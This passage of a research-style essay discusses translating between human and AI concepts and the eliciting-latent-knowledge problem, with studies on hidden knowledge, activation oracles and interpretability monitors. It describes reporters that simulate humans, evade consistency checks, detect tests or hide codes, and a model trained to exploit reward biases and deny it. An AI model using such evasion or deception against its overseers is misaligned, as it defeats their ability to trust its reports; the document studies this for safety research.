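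*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) shows this advantage in brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The researchers compressed each person's responses into a smaller space and fitted maps between people from at most 485 photographs that both had seen. To test a map, they translated one person's response to each of 515 other photographs and looked for the nearest response in the second person's space. An orthogonal map found the right photograph 88% of the time, an ordinary linear map 77%, and a linear map with a penalty on large weights 89%. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern between separately trained models, where an unconstrained linear map was at most marginally better than a rotation.

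People's and models' representations seem to differ by more than a rotation. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues mapped four models' representations of the photographs to people's brain responses, the best orthogonal-type map found the right photograph 29% of the time and the best penalised linear map 51% of the time. Unlike a rotation, a linear map can correct for a model that gives some features more weight than a person does. The closer match between people may be partly due to the method, because the researchers compressed every person's scans with the same kind of encoder.

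Having too few anchors may also explain a weak result in Moschella and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. They fed the final stage of one network relative representations from another. For three of the four networks, the final stage still scored between 75 and 85 out of 100. RexNet's scored only 53 to 60, compared with 80 when it received representations from its own network. RexNet was the only network whose space had more dimensions than there were anchors, but its design also differs from the others', so this evidence is suggestive at best.

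### Matching by relations alone

If relations to anchors can identify a concept, perhaps relations among the concepts can identify all of them without anchors. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) tested this in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* with a program called ABSURDIST. They were responding to Fodor's argument that if a concept's meaning depended on its relations to other concepts, two people with different beliefs might share no concepts.

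ABSURDIST knows only the distances D between concepts within each system. For every possible pairing of a concept *q* in one system with a concept *x* in the other, it keeps a score C(*q*,*x*) between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5. Support for the pairing is proportional to

Σ exp(−|D(*q*,*r*) − D(*x*,*y*)|) C(*r*,*y*)

where the sum covers all pairings of another concept *r* with another concept *y*. If *q* is as far from *r* as *x* is from *y*, this counts in favour of the pairing, but only to the extent that *r* and *y* already seem to match. Rival pairings that involve *q* or *x* lower the score. The program updates all the scores together, thousands of times.

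Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on simulated points, not on people or neural networks. They scattered points at random on a plane and made a second system by shifting each point slightly. With shifts of about 0.3% of the plane's width, the program matched every point correctly in 74% of trials with five points and in 92% with fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match because each point had more relations to identify it. But when the shifts doubled to 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen points fell to 17%.

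Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared people with models. They had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision of how similar 93 colours looked, and they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours from their numerical codes. They then discarded the labels and looked for the matching that best preserved the distances. Let Γ(*i*,*k*) be the weight that a matching gives to pairing colour *i* in one set with colour *k* in the other. Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, minimises

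Σ [D(*i*,*j*) − D′(*k*,*l*)]² Γ(*i*,*k*) Γ(*j*,*l*)

They ran the search 500 times from different starting points, kept the matching with the least mismatch, and only then used the labels to check it.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour | 0.71 | 4.3% |
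| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Chance accuracy is 1.1%. LAB's ratings correlated with people's almost as well as GPT-4's did, yet LAB matched hardly any colours correctly, so matching by relations needs much finer agreement than a good correlation implies. GPT-4's result is impressive, but it comes from comparing the model's answers with the average of hundreds of people's, so it does not show that the method could match one person's concepts to a model's activations.

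The method works on a much larger scale when translating only between models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text models' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent whole passages. The two models in each pair processed different texts, so no embeddings were known to match. The method, vec2vec, trains networks to map embeddings into a shared space and back out. It also trains a second set of networks to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translators to produce embeddings that the second set can't distinguish. Training also requires that translating an embedding there and back recover the original, and that translation preserve the similarities between texts. When Jha and colleagues dropped any one of these requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

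When passages were translated between five text models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one, out of 8,192 candidates, 82% to 100% of the time. Its cosine similarity to the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. With CLIP, which was also trained on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unreliable. In a test with two models of unrelated design, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. The main results come from the best of several runs.

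A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), is more stable and easier to understand. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves their similarities. The paired clusters serve as anchors for relative representations. A single pairing may be wrong, so the method repeats the process 30 times and joins the resulting representations. It uses these to find approximate partners for individual texts, then fits an orthogonal map to the pairs and refines it. On the same five models, accuracy was between 96% and 100%, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. For one pair of models, the method occasionally settled on a worse map with about 90% accuracy.

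Marcos-Manchón and colleagues applied Dar's method to their eight people, using photographs that only one of them had seen. It found the right photograph 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the orthogonal map fitted to shared photographs. Making the maps between the eight people consistent with one another raised this to 82%. So relations alone can match people with people, models with models, and people's colour ratings with GPT-4's. None of these studies matched people's concepts to a model's internal state without pairs.

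### When relations cannot decide

Two concepts can have the same set of distances to other concepts and still be distinguishable. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's examples, two of the five points each lie 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the others, but they differ in which point lies at which distance. ABSURDIST told them apart every time because it could identify the neighbour at each distance.

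This fails if the system is symmetric. Suppose the vault has a left door and a right door, 10 metres apart, and each is 6 metres from the guard's desk and 13 metres from the diamond's pedestal. The owner and the AI both know these distances. If we swap the two doors, every distance stays the same, so the correct translation and the swapped one fit equally well. More accurate distances would not help, and neither would a known pair for the desk, which is equally far from both doors. The anchor must be something the swap would move. If the owner and the AI both see someone come in through the left door, that observation identifies both doors.

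A near symmetry is almost as bad, because noise can hide a small difference. People use opposites such as "open" and "closed" about the same things, so the two have similar relations to most other concepts and are likely to be nearly symmetric.

Round trips do not reveal when two concepts have been swapped, because swapping them again on the way back restores both. Dhimoila and colleagues found that round-trip accuracy was also a poor guide to alignment in practice. Without alignment training, their sparse autoencoders scored 0.56 on round trips but only 0.01 on alignment. Training on translation with matched pairs raised the alignment score to 0.47 but lowered the round-trip score to 0.12.

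Symmetry also helps explain why matching overall distributions worked in those tests only with a few matched pairs. If the points in each space formed a round, bell-shaped cloud, every rotation would match the two clouds equally well. Dar's method succeeds because real embeddings form unevenly spaced clusters.

### How one bad anchor spreads

The damage from a wrong anchor depends on the method. In a relative representation with 300 anchors, a wrong anchor spoils one of the 300 entries in each concept's list. In a linear map fitted to the minimum number of anchors, it can do much more harm. If a concept *x* equals *c*₁*a*₁ + … + *c*_d*a*_d, the map translates it as *c*₁*b*₁ + … + *c*_d*b*_d, so an error *e* in *b*₁ becomes an error of *c*₁*e* in the translation of *x*. The error is smaller for concepts between the anchors, where the weights are small, and larger for concepts far outside them.

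Suppose one of the AI's activations rises steadily with the temperature of the vault, and a researcher calibrates it with two anchors, at 18°C and 20°C. If the researcher misreads the second as 20.5°C, the translation is off by only 0.25°C when the true temperature is 19°C, but by 5.5°C when it is 40°C, which would suggest a fire. Extra anchors reduce this error. With nine, one at each degree from 16°C to 24°C, misreading the highest by half a degree causes an error of about 0.7°C at 40°C.

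When a method matches concepts by their relations, each correct match makes other correct matches more likely, and a wrong match can lead to more wrong ones. On systems of fifteen points, Goldstone and Rogosky's ABSURDIST matched 31% of the points correctly without help. Giving it one correct pair would have raised this to about 36% if the other matches had not improved, but the figure rose far more. A wrong pair would presumably spread errors in a similar way. In the symmetric vault, mistaking the left door for the right would reverse everything else that differs only by side, and the result would still fit the distances perfectly.

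### Why anchors from one region travel badly

Even exact anchors can produce wrong translations outside the range they cover. Suppose the AI's activation stops rising once the temperature passes 30°C. Nine exact anchors between 16°C and 24°C won't reveal this. The line fitted to them will keep rising while the activation stays flat, so the activation for a fire will be translated as 30°C.

Jha and colleagues' translators had a similar problem, although they learned from unpaired data. The researchers trained them on web search questions and Wikipedia answers, then tested them on medical records. In half of the 20 combinations of source and target model, a translated record was closest to its correct match less than a quarter of the time. The lowest rate was 1%, even though the translations in that combination had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to their correct matches.

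Medical records are hard to tell apart because they resemble one another, but this does not explain the whole drop in accuracy from Wikipedia text to medical records. Two of the models, GTE and E5, are so alike that their embeddings match without translation. Before translation, 98% of GTE's embeddings of the records were closest to the right E5 embedding, compared with only 54% afterward. The same translator had scored 99% on the Wikipedia text.

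Translation preserved some coarse meaning. For most pairs of unrelated models, translated records were better than untranslated ones for guessing a disease mentioned in the record, including diseases that rarely appeared in the training data. Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that their shared space is universal. The evidence seems stronger for general topics than for the details that distinguish one patient from another.

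Anchors from another source can still work if they cover enough ground. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good English product reviews from bad ones, and then gave it reviews in other languages, which separate models had encoded. The scores are out of 100:

| Language of the review | No anchors | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 44 | 83 | 79 |
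| French | 54 | 78 | 70 |
| Japanese | 49 | 66 | 66 |

The Wikipedia sentences were varied, though they were not reviews, and the language models had learned from broad collections of text. Whether the anchors vary in the ways that the new concepts do probably matters more than whether they come from the same source.

### Concepts that the anchors do not reach

The argument about the direction *u* applies to every method that starts from anchor pairs. Any concept is the sum of two parts, a weighted sum of the anchors and a remainder at right angles to all of them, and the pairs determine how to translate only the first part. If a concept consists entirely of the remainder, its relative representation is all zeros, the same as that of every other such concept. For example, if all the anchors in the vault concern the door, the lamp and the guard, we can't use them to distinguish the weight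 on the pedestal from the humidity when both vary independently of the anchors.

Relations among the remaining concepts may still help. The AI's variable for weight might relate to its variables for the floor and the pedestal in the same way that the owner's concept of weight relates to the owner's other concepts. But this is again matching by relations, which is sensitive to noise and symmetry, and it requires the owner to already have a concept of weight.

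Nearly all the successes above concern concepts that both sides have. Every test photograph, colour and passage had a correct partner, and the usual score is how often the method found it. These tests are good evidence that anchors can place a new concept among shared ones, but they don't show what happens when a concept has no partner. A search for the nearest match will return something even then.

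Goldstone and Rogosky considered the case where a concept in one system has no match in the other. In their example, Joan and John both know about mushrooms, fungi and spores, but only Joan knows about truffles and only John knows about morels. They ran a simulation with two systems of four points on a plane, where three points in each system had a match and one did not. ABSURDIST paired the three and left the odd ones alone. A translator for an AI would also need to be able to report that it has found no match, but in a far larger and noisier system.

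## Can anchors make an AI report what only it knows?

A person can check a translation only where their own observations settle the matter, but they need it most where those observations fail. The owner of the vault has little reason to ask the AI about the diamond while they can see it, but needs the AI's answer when the picture they see is false. Christiano and colleagues named the task of getting that answer *eliciting latent knowledge*. Anchors could help by fixing a translation in easy cases that one then applies to hard ones. However, at least two translations fit the easy cases perfectly, and one of them fails when the picture is false.

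### Two reporters with the same answers

In the full version of the problem, the vault's AI has a *predictor* and a planner. The predictor uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery to predict what the camera will show next. The planner tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a person. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. A sequence that loses the diamond but produces a reassuring video therefore gets the same score as one that keeps the diamond safe.

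But to predict a false picture, the predictor must somehow represent whatever makes it false. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" Researchers train it on situations people can label confidently, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

This training could produce two very different reporters. Suppose the person and the predictor each model the world as a network of linked variables. The *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's, so it answers no if the predictor's variables correspond to an empty pedestal, whatever the video shows. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

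Labels from a person aren't enough to train the translator rather than the simulator. Both reporters give the same answer wherever the person's conclusion is right, so even a million more labels of that sort wouldn't distinguish them. Labels from situations where the person is wrong make things worse, because they reward the simulator for copying the mistake and penalize the translator for being right. Anchors have the same weakness, since an anchor is a variable that the person's observations determine. A researcher can confirm an anchor only in situations where the two reporters agree.

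### Why the appearance is the better anchor

Searching for shared variables makes matters worse, because it favours the simulator's concept over the translator's. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on 90% of nights, and on a tenth of the other nights a false picture hides its absence. Out of 100 typical nights, the diamond is there on 90, visibly gone on 9, and gone behind a false picture on 1. If the video shows an empty pedestal, the diamond is certainly gone. If it shows a diamond, as it does on 91 nights, there is one chance in 91 that the picture is false. That is an uncertainty of h(1/91), or 0.087 bits, so the redundancy error of "the diamond is there" is

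0.91 × 0.087 ≈ 0.08 bits

"The video shows a diamond" has no redundancy error. The owner can see it on the screen, and the AI's state contains it because the predictor's task is to predict the video. A method that looks for what two views share most exactly will therefore find whether the video shows a diamond before it finds whether the diamond is actually there.

An error of 0.08 bits is small compared with the 0.47 bits of entropy in whether the diamond is there, so a lenient researcher could accept both variables as anchors. The researcher would still have to decide which one "the diamond is there" refers to, and the two agree on 99 nights out of 100. If deception is rarer, and a false picture hides only one absence in a hundred, the error of the fact falls to 0.01 bits, but the choice is no easier because the two variables then differ on only one night in a thousand.

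The mediation condition also favours the appearance ("the video shows a diamond") over the fact ("the diamond is there"). Suppose for simplicity that the AI's state consists only of whether the diamond is there and what the video will show. Once we know whether the video shows a diamond, the video gives no further information about that state, so the appearance has a mediation error of zero. The fact has an error of about 0.05 bits, because when the diamond is gone, the video and the AI's state still share the information about whether the picture is false. The appearance is therefore an exact natural latent over the two views, while the fact is only an approximate one.

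### A scale and a second room

One reply is to give the owner more views. Suppose there is also a scale under the pedestal and a camera in the next room, which anyone taking the diamond must pass through. When the diamond is gone, each fails to show it a tenth of the time, as the video does. The table adds the mediation error to the redundancy errors from each view. With three views, the mediation error is all the dependence remaining among them.

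| Views compared | Total error of "the diamond is there" (bits) | Total error of "the video shows a diamond" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Video and AI's state | 0.13 | 0 |
| Video and scale, with unrelated failures | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Video, scale and next room, with unrelated failures | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Video, scale and next room, which always fail together | 0.33 | 0 |

With only the video and the scale, the appearance still has the lower total, because a copy of one of two views always mediates between them. Adding the camera in the next room reverses this. Someone who knows only what the video shows can still use the scale to better predict what the other camera will show, so the appearance leaves about 0.06 bits of dependence unexplained, while the fact leaves none. Comparing sensors with one another can therefore pick out the fact, as we would hope if the fact is redundant across parts of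 the world.

This works only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Dust on a lens doesn't affect a scale, but a thief who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to tamper with every sensor. A planner that searches for good-looking readings will favour plans that mislead all the sensors at once. Sensors that always fail together are effectively one sensor, and their shared appearance is again a perfect natural latent.

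Adding sensors also doesn't solve the original problem when a researcher compares everything the owner sees with the AI's state. With a video and a scale that fail independently, the owner overlooks a missing diamond only one time in a hundred, and the redundancy error of the fact falls to 0.01 bits. But "the video and the scale both indicate a diamond" has an error of zero. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. They expect that sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and they consider it dangerous if the owner has to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

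### Labels from people who know more

Researchers could also look for labels that don't come from watching. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to mislead a second person, and then label what really happened. In these staged cases, a reporter that simulates the second person would give the wrong answer, while the direct translator would give the right one.

Christiano and colleagues object that training could instead produce a simulator of a better observer, one who checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still fail when a plan depends on physics that no person understands. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. But producing their explanations might take far more computation than producing the predictor did, just as predicting how a protein folds may take less computation than explaining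 why. As a last resort, a search could find whatever change to the person's own model gives the best predictions, and the person could adopt it. But the best model might have no variable for diamonds, and the person could then label only the video itself.

These are worst cases, and staged nights would still be useful. They rule out a simulator of a naive observer, and each improvement in the labels leaves fewer situations in which the remaining candidates disagree. But staged nights don't show which of those candidates training has produced.

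### Agreement among many predictors

A researcher might train several predictors, give each a reporter, and trust only the answers on which the reporters agree. Direct translators should agree, since they all describe the same diamond, but human simulators should agree at least as well. Every predictor outputs video in the same format, and a simulator needs little besides that video, so one simulator can work for all of them. A direct translator depends more on how its particular predictor represents the world internally. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on a public contest held in early 2022, notes that agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. Even then, it may help the simulators more.

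Christiano and colleagues tried to use this difference by penalising any reporter that works with many predictors. A simulator could evade the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor's internals and answering nonsense if they did not match what it had memorised, so that it worked with only one predictor. It would have little to memorise if the predictor were simple to describe, as a simulation of countless atoms under a few laws would be. Two contest entries proposed penalising reporters that someone could easily convert into ones that work with many predictors. The Center's counterexample is a simulator whose workings are so scrambled that converting it would be as hard as building a new one.

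### Penalties on the simulator

A penalty on complexity may rule out a human simulator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the simulator's size depends only on the person's model, while the translator can grow with the predictor. If the predictor works with atoms and the person thinks in terms of furniture, the translator has to define furniture in terms of atoms. If the predictor is large and strange enough, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty selects the simulator.

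Penalising computation time is more promising. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to repeat the inference from the video. That advantage could persist as predictors grow, but it exists only if the training questions require inference that is hard for the simulator. People must also be able to label those questions. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that meets both requirements, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones.

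*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that depend on results the predictor reaches late. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it produces the predicted video, and a simulator should have to wait for the video. But the predictor may work out what the owner will believe even earlier. If it has already worked out that the owner will notice nothing, whether or not the theft goes ahead, a reporter could answer "it is there" without waiting to learn whether anyone takes the diamond.

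Another check compares answers across situations. Suppose the same trick is used on a series of nearly identical nights, but becomes slightly harder to see each time. A simulator reports the theft every night until the trick becomes invisible, then abruptly changes its answer, although almost nothing in the vault has changed. Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and distance between the predictor's activations may be a poor one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the text but makes it describe a very different world. A reporter could also learn to look consistent under whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, but describe their argument for this as far from watertight.

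### What the contest added

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Center awarded 32 prizes and found that most entries explored approaches it had also considered. Several families of ideas came with new counterexamples:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | A reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video |
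| Compress the state before the reporter reads it | Too little detail remains to work out what the owner will see | The compressor simulates a person and keeps only that person's answers |
| Train a series of ever stronger predictors, changing the reporter slightly each time | Direct translation may be simplest for a weak predictor, and small updates may preserve it | A stronger predictor starts to predict in a wholly new way, and adding a simulator is the simplest way to cover it |
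| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers contain useful information in a simple form | The reporter hides a code for the second AI in its choice of answers |

The counterexamples differ in strength. For instance, the Center was unsure whether a compressor could feasibly work as the table describes. None of the counterexamples shows that training is likely to produce a simulator. The Center's method rejects a proposal if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails. Even so, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance in 2021 that a solution exists for the worst case.

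### What the problem takes for granted

In the worst case, the predictor's concepts may be very strange, but the problem makes sense only if they overlap somewhere with a person's. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the AI knew better. This is clearest when the AI correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while its reporter denies that the event happened. Something in the predictor must then correspond to "the diamond is gone", or there would be no direct translator to find. They admit that they can't say precisely what a direct translation should do or why one should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the person's both predict well because each corresponds to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the person's.

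The overlap may need to include more than referring to the same object. For example, one could follow a ship by radar, or by its timetable and the crew's letters home. The radar position changes smoothly, while the other jumps from port to port. A translation that equates them will be right on most days but wrong when the ship leaves its route. If the person and the AI track the diamond for similar reasons, its relations to known anchors could distinguish whether it is there from whether it appears to be. The diamond stays where it is until something moves it, and removing it changes the scale, the video and the next room, whereas changing the picture alone affects only what the owner sees and believes.

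The following test is probably the best use of anchors here, and a contest entry by Abram Demski came close to it. We start with a night when the reporter says that the diamond is there, and make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns this answer into a no. The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the change, and we check whether the reporter's other answers make sense. If the reporter is a direct translator, it should now say that the scale reads empty.

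The Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the state for signs of such a test. Normally it simulates a person's answers. If that part has changed, it decodes the change into a supposition and simulates the answers a person would give under that supposition. The smallest change that flips the answer is then a change to this part, and all the other answers will be coherent. A researcher might avoid this by using anchors found in advance with probes too simple to contain such a scheme. That would require each fact to have a fixed place in the network, which the Center doubts is generally true. For example, a predictor that keeps a list of facts might store them in the order it encountered them.

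Another approach is to separate appearance from fact in the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes training a predictor on statements that distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". In the vault, "the camera showed a diamond" would be an observation, and "the diamond is there" would be a hypothesis that might explain it. Training would never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, which removes one incentive to tell the owner what the owner wants to hear. But the proposal specifies what this marking must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. And if nobody can check a hypothesis, the predictor has to learn what it means from the wider pattern of evidence. If that pattern fits "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is there" as well as it fits "the diamond is there", the marking alone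 doesn't seem to determine which meaning the predictor learns.

### Experiments with hidden knowledge

Experiments can measure how often a reporter finds information that a model's output conceals. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied "quirky" language models, which were trained to make systematic errors. Linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when the outputs were wrong.

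*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, using a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3. Its makers had trained it to exploit made-up biases in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. One such bias was a preference for mentioning countries' populations in brackets. Dietz and colleagues trained an "honest persona" in extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user, then switch on so the persona can review the answer.

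The persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and correctly passed 95.3% of those that did not. Without the persona, the model reported none of the exploiting answers. An ordinary copy of Llama, which was given the answers but had never learned the biases, flagged 46.1%. A persona trained without any examples of this kind of cheating did almost as well as the best persona, at 96.3%. In its written reviews, the persona often described the specific bias, which an outside reader could not have known.

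This is good evidence that honest reporting can generalise beyond its training topics to information the reviewer lacks. It is weaker evidence that the persona reads the state in which the model wrote its answer. In the best versions, the extra weights are also active while the persona rereads the conversation, which alters the original activations. When Dietz and colleagues left those activations unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96% to 85–87%. People had also invented the biases, so the hidden knowledge was already in human concepts.

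### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a reporter that answers questions in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2025, make one by training a copy of the model under study to answer questions about that model's activations, which they insert into the copy's input. The oracle doesn't need a new probe for each question, but its training determines how it answers and may also cause it to omit things.

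Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found such omissions in July. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to play a word game in which each copy has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. One oracle trained on activations from the original model. Others trained on activations from the copies with secrets. One would expect an oracle to become especially good at reading the copy on which it trained. These are the results for copies that received only word-game data and were willing to give hints:

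| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the secret word | Named it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the copy it had trained on. When a single copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, oracles trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse. A linear probe could still read the secret word from the oracle's late layers, so the oracle represented the word but failed to report it. Removing the oracle's training updates from its middle layers, 18 to 23, did the most to restore the answer.

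A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in every activation the oracle saw in training, whatever the question. A constant signal doesn't help answer any particular question, so the oracle could have learned to ignore it. If so, a reporter trained on one AI could fail to report whatever that AI represents all the time, which might include a lasting goal. The evidence so far comes from one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all requests for the secret. The results also show that a successful probe doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, even when both read the same activations.

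### Describing activations without labels

Researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this restriction. A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of language models trained together. One describes an activation in a few paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their score is the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions capture, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for perfect reconstruction. After initial training on summaries, the pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

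This is close to the most common version of the contest proposal to reward usefulness to a second AI, in which the second AI guesses the predictor's activations. The Center's objection about hidden codes applies to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or even relevant. They rely on the initial training, and a penalty for drifting away from it, to keep the descriptions readable. But the initial training uses summaries that another AI wrote after reading the same text as the model under study. These summaries give what an outside reader would conclude, which is also what a human simulator would report. Only tests can show how far the later training moves the descriptions towards what the model itself represents.

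Some tests are encouraging. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that the model was planning to rhyme this with "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model had answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. They suggested that it had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was not English, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

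The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, they might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. A score of 0.8 also leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained. That fifth could easily include a fact like the missing diamond, which matters on one night in a hundred and barely affects the average.

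The hardest claims to check are those about what a model believes but does not say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They had no record of its true beliefs to compare with, so they checked whether the signs varied as expected. The signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports the method, but a tool that described only how artificial a conversation looked would show the same pattern. To tell whether the descriptions reflect Claude's suspicion or only the conversation's appearance, researchers would need conversations that look equally artificial but give Claude different reasons to believe they are real.

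Companies now need such tools more. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The vault's owner would have good reason to check the vault if such a tool reported that the diamond was gone, but should not skip checking because it reported that all was well.

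## What happens when only one side perceives the relevant structure?

The owner and the AI in the vault could both represent whether the diamond was there. In other cases, the human or the AI has no variable for the fact, so there is nothing on that side to translate into. This can happen because the observer's data contain no trace of the fact, or because the observer can't recognise the trace.

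### Four parts of the information about a fact

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to sort information by who has it. Let Y be a fact about a situation, X₁ the person's view and X₂ the AI's view. *Partial information decomposition* divides what the two views reveal about Y into information available to both, to the person only, to the AI only, and only to someone who combines the views. The parts must add up as follows:

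I(Y;X₁) = both + person only

I(Y;X₂) = both + AI only

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = both + person only + AI only + combined only

Suppose a courier will use either the left or the right door tonight, with equal probability, and a guard signals which one with a lamp. On some days a lit lamp means "left" and on others it means "right", and both codes are equally likely. The owner has a card with today's code but can't see the lamp, while the AI sees the lamp but doesn't know the code. The lamp and the card each give 0 bits about the door, because either one alone leaves both doors equally likely. Together they identify the door, which is 1 bit. Mathematicians call this relation *exclusive or*, because the door is left when exactly one of two conditions holds, that the lamp is lit or that today's code uses a lit lamp to mean "right".

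| Fact | Both | Person only | AI only | Combined only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a door that both can see is open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the scale, which only the AI can read, is empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which door the courier will use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Which of three places the diamond is in | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last row adapts an example from Williams and Beer. The diamond is equally likely to be in the vault, in the next room or outside the building. The owner can see only the vault and the AI only the next room. Each view alone gives 0.92 bits, because it confirms or rules out one of the three places. Only the two views together can show that the diamond has left the building.

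The three equations have four unknowns, so we have to define one part before we can solve for the others. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information the two views give about it, and they define the shared part as the average of these minimums. Critics soon found a case where this seems wrong. Suppose the owner sees only whether the door is open, the AI sees only whether the scale is empty, and the two facts are unrelated. If Y is the pair of facts, the formula gives 1 bit of shared information, although the owner and the AI know nothing in common.

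Researchers have since proposed many replacements. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. No definition can have all the properties people want, because some of them contradict each other. Even the common information of Gács and Körner doesn't work as the shared part, because it can make the combined part negative. Suppose the owner and the AI each have a reading of the door that is independently wrong 10% of the time. Each reading gives 0.53 bits about the door, and the pair gives 0.74. The common information of the readings is 0, so the combined part would be 0.74 − 0.53 − 0.53, or −0.32 bits. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) proves a related impossibility result for views that are independent of each other.

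This dispute is less of a problem for anchors. If each view determines Y completely, all three totals equal H(Y). Subtracting one equation from another then shows that every part except the shared one is 0, as long as no part can be negative. In the exclusive-or case, two totals are 0, so the first three parts must also be 0. The definitions disagree about mixed cases, but a researcher can report the three totals for those, which nobody disputes.

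The decomposition covers only part of a fact that neither view settles. The four parts do not include H(Y|X₁,X₂), the uncertainty that remains after combining the views.

### Race in X-ray images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. The researchers treated race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On data from hospitals not used in training, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

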